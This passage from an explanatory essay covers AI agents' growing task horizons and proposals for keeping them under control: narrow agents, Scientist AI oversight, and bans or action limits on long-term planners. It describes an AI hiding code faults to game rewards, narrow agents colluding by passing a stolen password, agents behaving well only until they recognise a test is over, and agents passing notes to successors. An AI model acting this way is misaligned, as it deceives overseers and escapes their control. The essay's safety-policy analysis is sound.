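| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
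| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first two values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), published before a correction that lowered recent models' results by up to 20 per cent. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but said they were not robust.

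These hours measure how long the work would take a human, not how long the AI runs. The AI may need far less time, as GPT-5.5 did in AISI's test, or run for days on a task it never finishes. METR's measure also differs from the horizon of a goal, which is how far into the future a system cares about events. A model could complete a month of human work in an afternoon and place no value on anything that happens later. The growth in METR's figures therefore doesn't show that models have acquired longer-term goals.

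Developers are quickly extending the work they can hand over to AI models. In METR's January figures, the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, around the middle of 2028. The trend may not continue, and a model that fails half the time still needs supervision.

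Giving an AI longer tasks can reduce the time people spend checking its work. Suppose a project would take a person 2,000 hours, and a manager needs half an hour to review each piece of the AI's work. If each piece would take a person one hour, the reviews take 1,000 hours. With 16-hour pieces, they take about 63 hours, assuming a longer piece takes no more time to review. A company that insists on one-hour pieces could lose customers to a competitor that allows longer ones.

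Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to let AI make strategic decisions. He may be right about a company's board, which has reasons to keep control. But a manager who accepts longer pieces of work also hands over many smaller decisions without deciding to delegate strategy. A reader of Drexler's work made the related objection that, although services may be enough for the productive economy, an individual who wants more money would greatly value an agent that can earn it with hardly any supervision.

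Attempts to prevent cheating may also lead developers towards longer tasks. One reply to Barak and Edelman considers an AI that writes software for a business. If the developers reward code that looks good, the AI may learn to write code that looks better than it is. The developers can instead run the code and reward the results. If the AI then learns to hide faults that appear a week later, they can reward it for the results after a month. Each change makes the current form of cheating harder but also gives the AI a reason to plan further ahead.

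### Agents with one specialism

Designers can restrict what the system knows instead of shortening the task. Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and enough ways to act on the world. A narrow agent has goals but much less of the other two. It might know a great deal about driving but very little about persuasion or hacking, and be able to control only a car.

They suggest building such systems with the help of Scientist AI, a general AI that has no goals of its own. Scientist AI would write training examples for one field, and the designers would leave out any field that could help the narrow system escape. The result could be better than any person at its job and still, they argue, be unable to escape human control by itself. Scientist AI could also check each action the narrow agent proposes and block those that might cause harm.

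Bengio and colleagues say that narrow agents "might be operated safely", but only if their abilities are weak enough to make the risk of losing control sufficiently small. An agent that drives a car could realistically meet that condition. An agent that runs a business would find it much harder, because it would have to negotiate, write software and handle money. Leaving out knowledge also makes a system less capable, because AI systems learn better from a wide variety of subjects. Still, some narrow systems outperform general ones in their own field, such as chess or protein structure prediction.

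The remaining risks arise when a narrow agent gets help. It might find a way to create a more capable version of itself. Several narrow agents might also collude if each has a skill that the others lack. For example, an agent that can write persuasive messages could obtain a password and give it to one that can program. Neither could do much damage alone, but together they might achieve their goals more easily, at people's expense.

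Drexler thinks that collusion is fragile, even between superintelligent systems, and that designers can therefore readily prevent it. The message board that OpenAI's agents shared in July 2026 suggests that collusion can be harder to prevent than he expected. But those agents were general systems, and nearly all of them were copies of one model. Narrow agents with different training and different goals would have less in common, and nobody has shown that they would cooperate as easily.

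### A ban on long-term planners

If competition favours long-term planners, developers who accept limits voluntarily will be at a disadvantage. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon.

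The case for a ban rests on the difficulty of testing. To find out whether a very capable agent would escape human control, testers would have to give it a real chance to escape, and it might succeed. They could use a simulation instead, but an agent that recognised the simulation would have a reason to behave well until it was released. Cohen warned in the Center for AI Policy interview that such tests could work for years, lead to hundreds of papers, and then fail with the first agent that recognised the simulation.

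Regulators would need a practical way to decide which agents are too capable. Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need in order to escape, then estimating how much computation it would take to train an agent that has them. Systems trained with less computation would be exempt, as would systems that purely imitate people. He admitted this measure is crude and would catch some harmless systems. He thought regulators should relax the rules once researchers know how to make such agents safe.

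The definition could also miss dangerous systems. It covers algorithms *designed* to prefer plans that work over a long period, but a system trained only on short tasks may acquire a long-term goal that nobody designed. A chain of short tasks might also fall outside the rule, unless regulators treated the whole chain as one algorithm.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) agrees with the aim but objects to measuring training computation, because much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation it uses while working. Regulators can't easily measure that either, since agents can run in parallel and store results to reuse later. He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person's involvement. If experience shows that sequences of 100 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow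 101, and so on.

This rule is simpler because counting an agent's actions is easier than judging its plans. But agents can join short sequences into longer ones, as the ones at OpenAI did when they left notes and programs for their successors. A regulator would have to decide whether the count restarts when a new agent continues an old one's work.

Governments have so far regulated AI less strictly than Cohen and colleagues wanted. The European Union's AI Act also uses a training computation threshold, set at 10^25 operations, but developers of models above it face extra duties, such as technical documentation, rather than a ban. When Cohen gave his interview in September 2024, California's governor was considering SB 1047, a bill that covered AI capable of causing mass casualties or at least half a billion dollars in damage. Cohen said the bill wasn't really about losing control of AI.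 The governor vetoed it later that month.

Cohen conceded that a law strong enough to solve the problem might not be politically feasible yet, and suggested export controls and more openness about safety tests in the meantime. He and Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the proposal for a ban, later developed the idea of Scientist AI. They hope it will reduce the need for agents in research, and they designed it to check the actions of agents that others build anyway.
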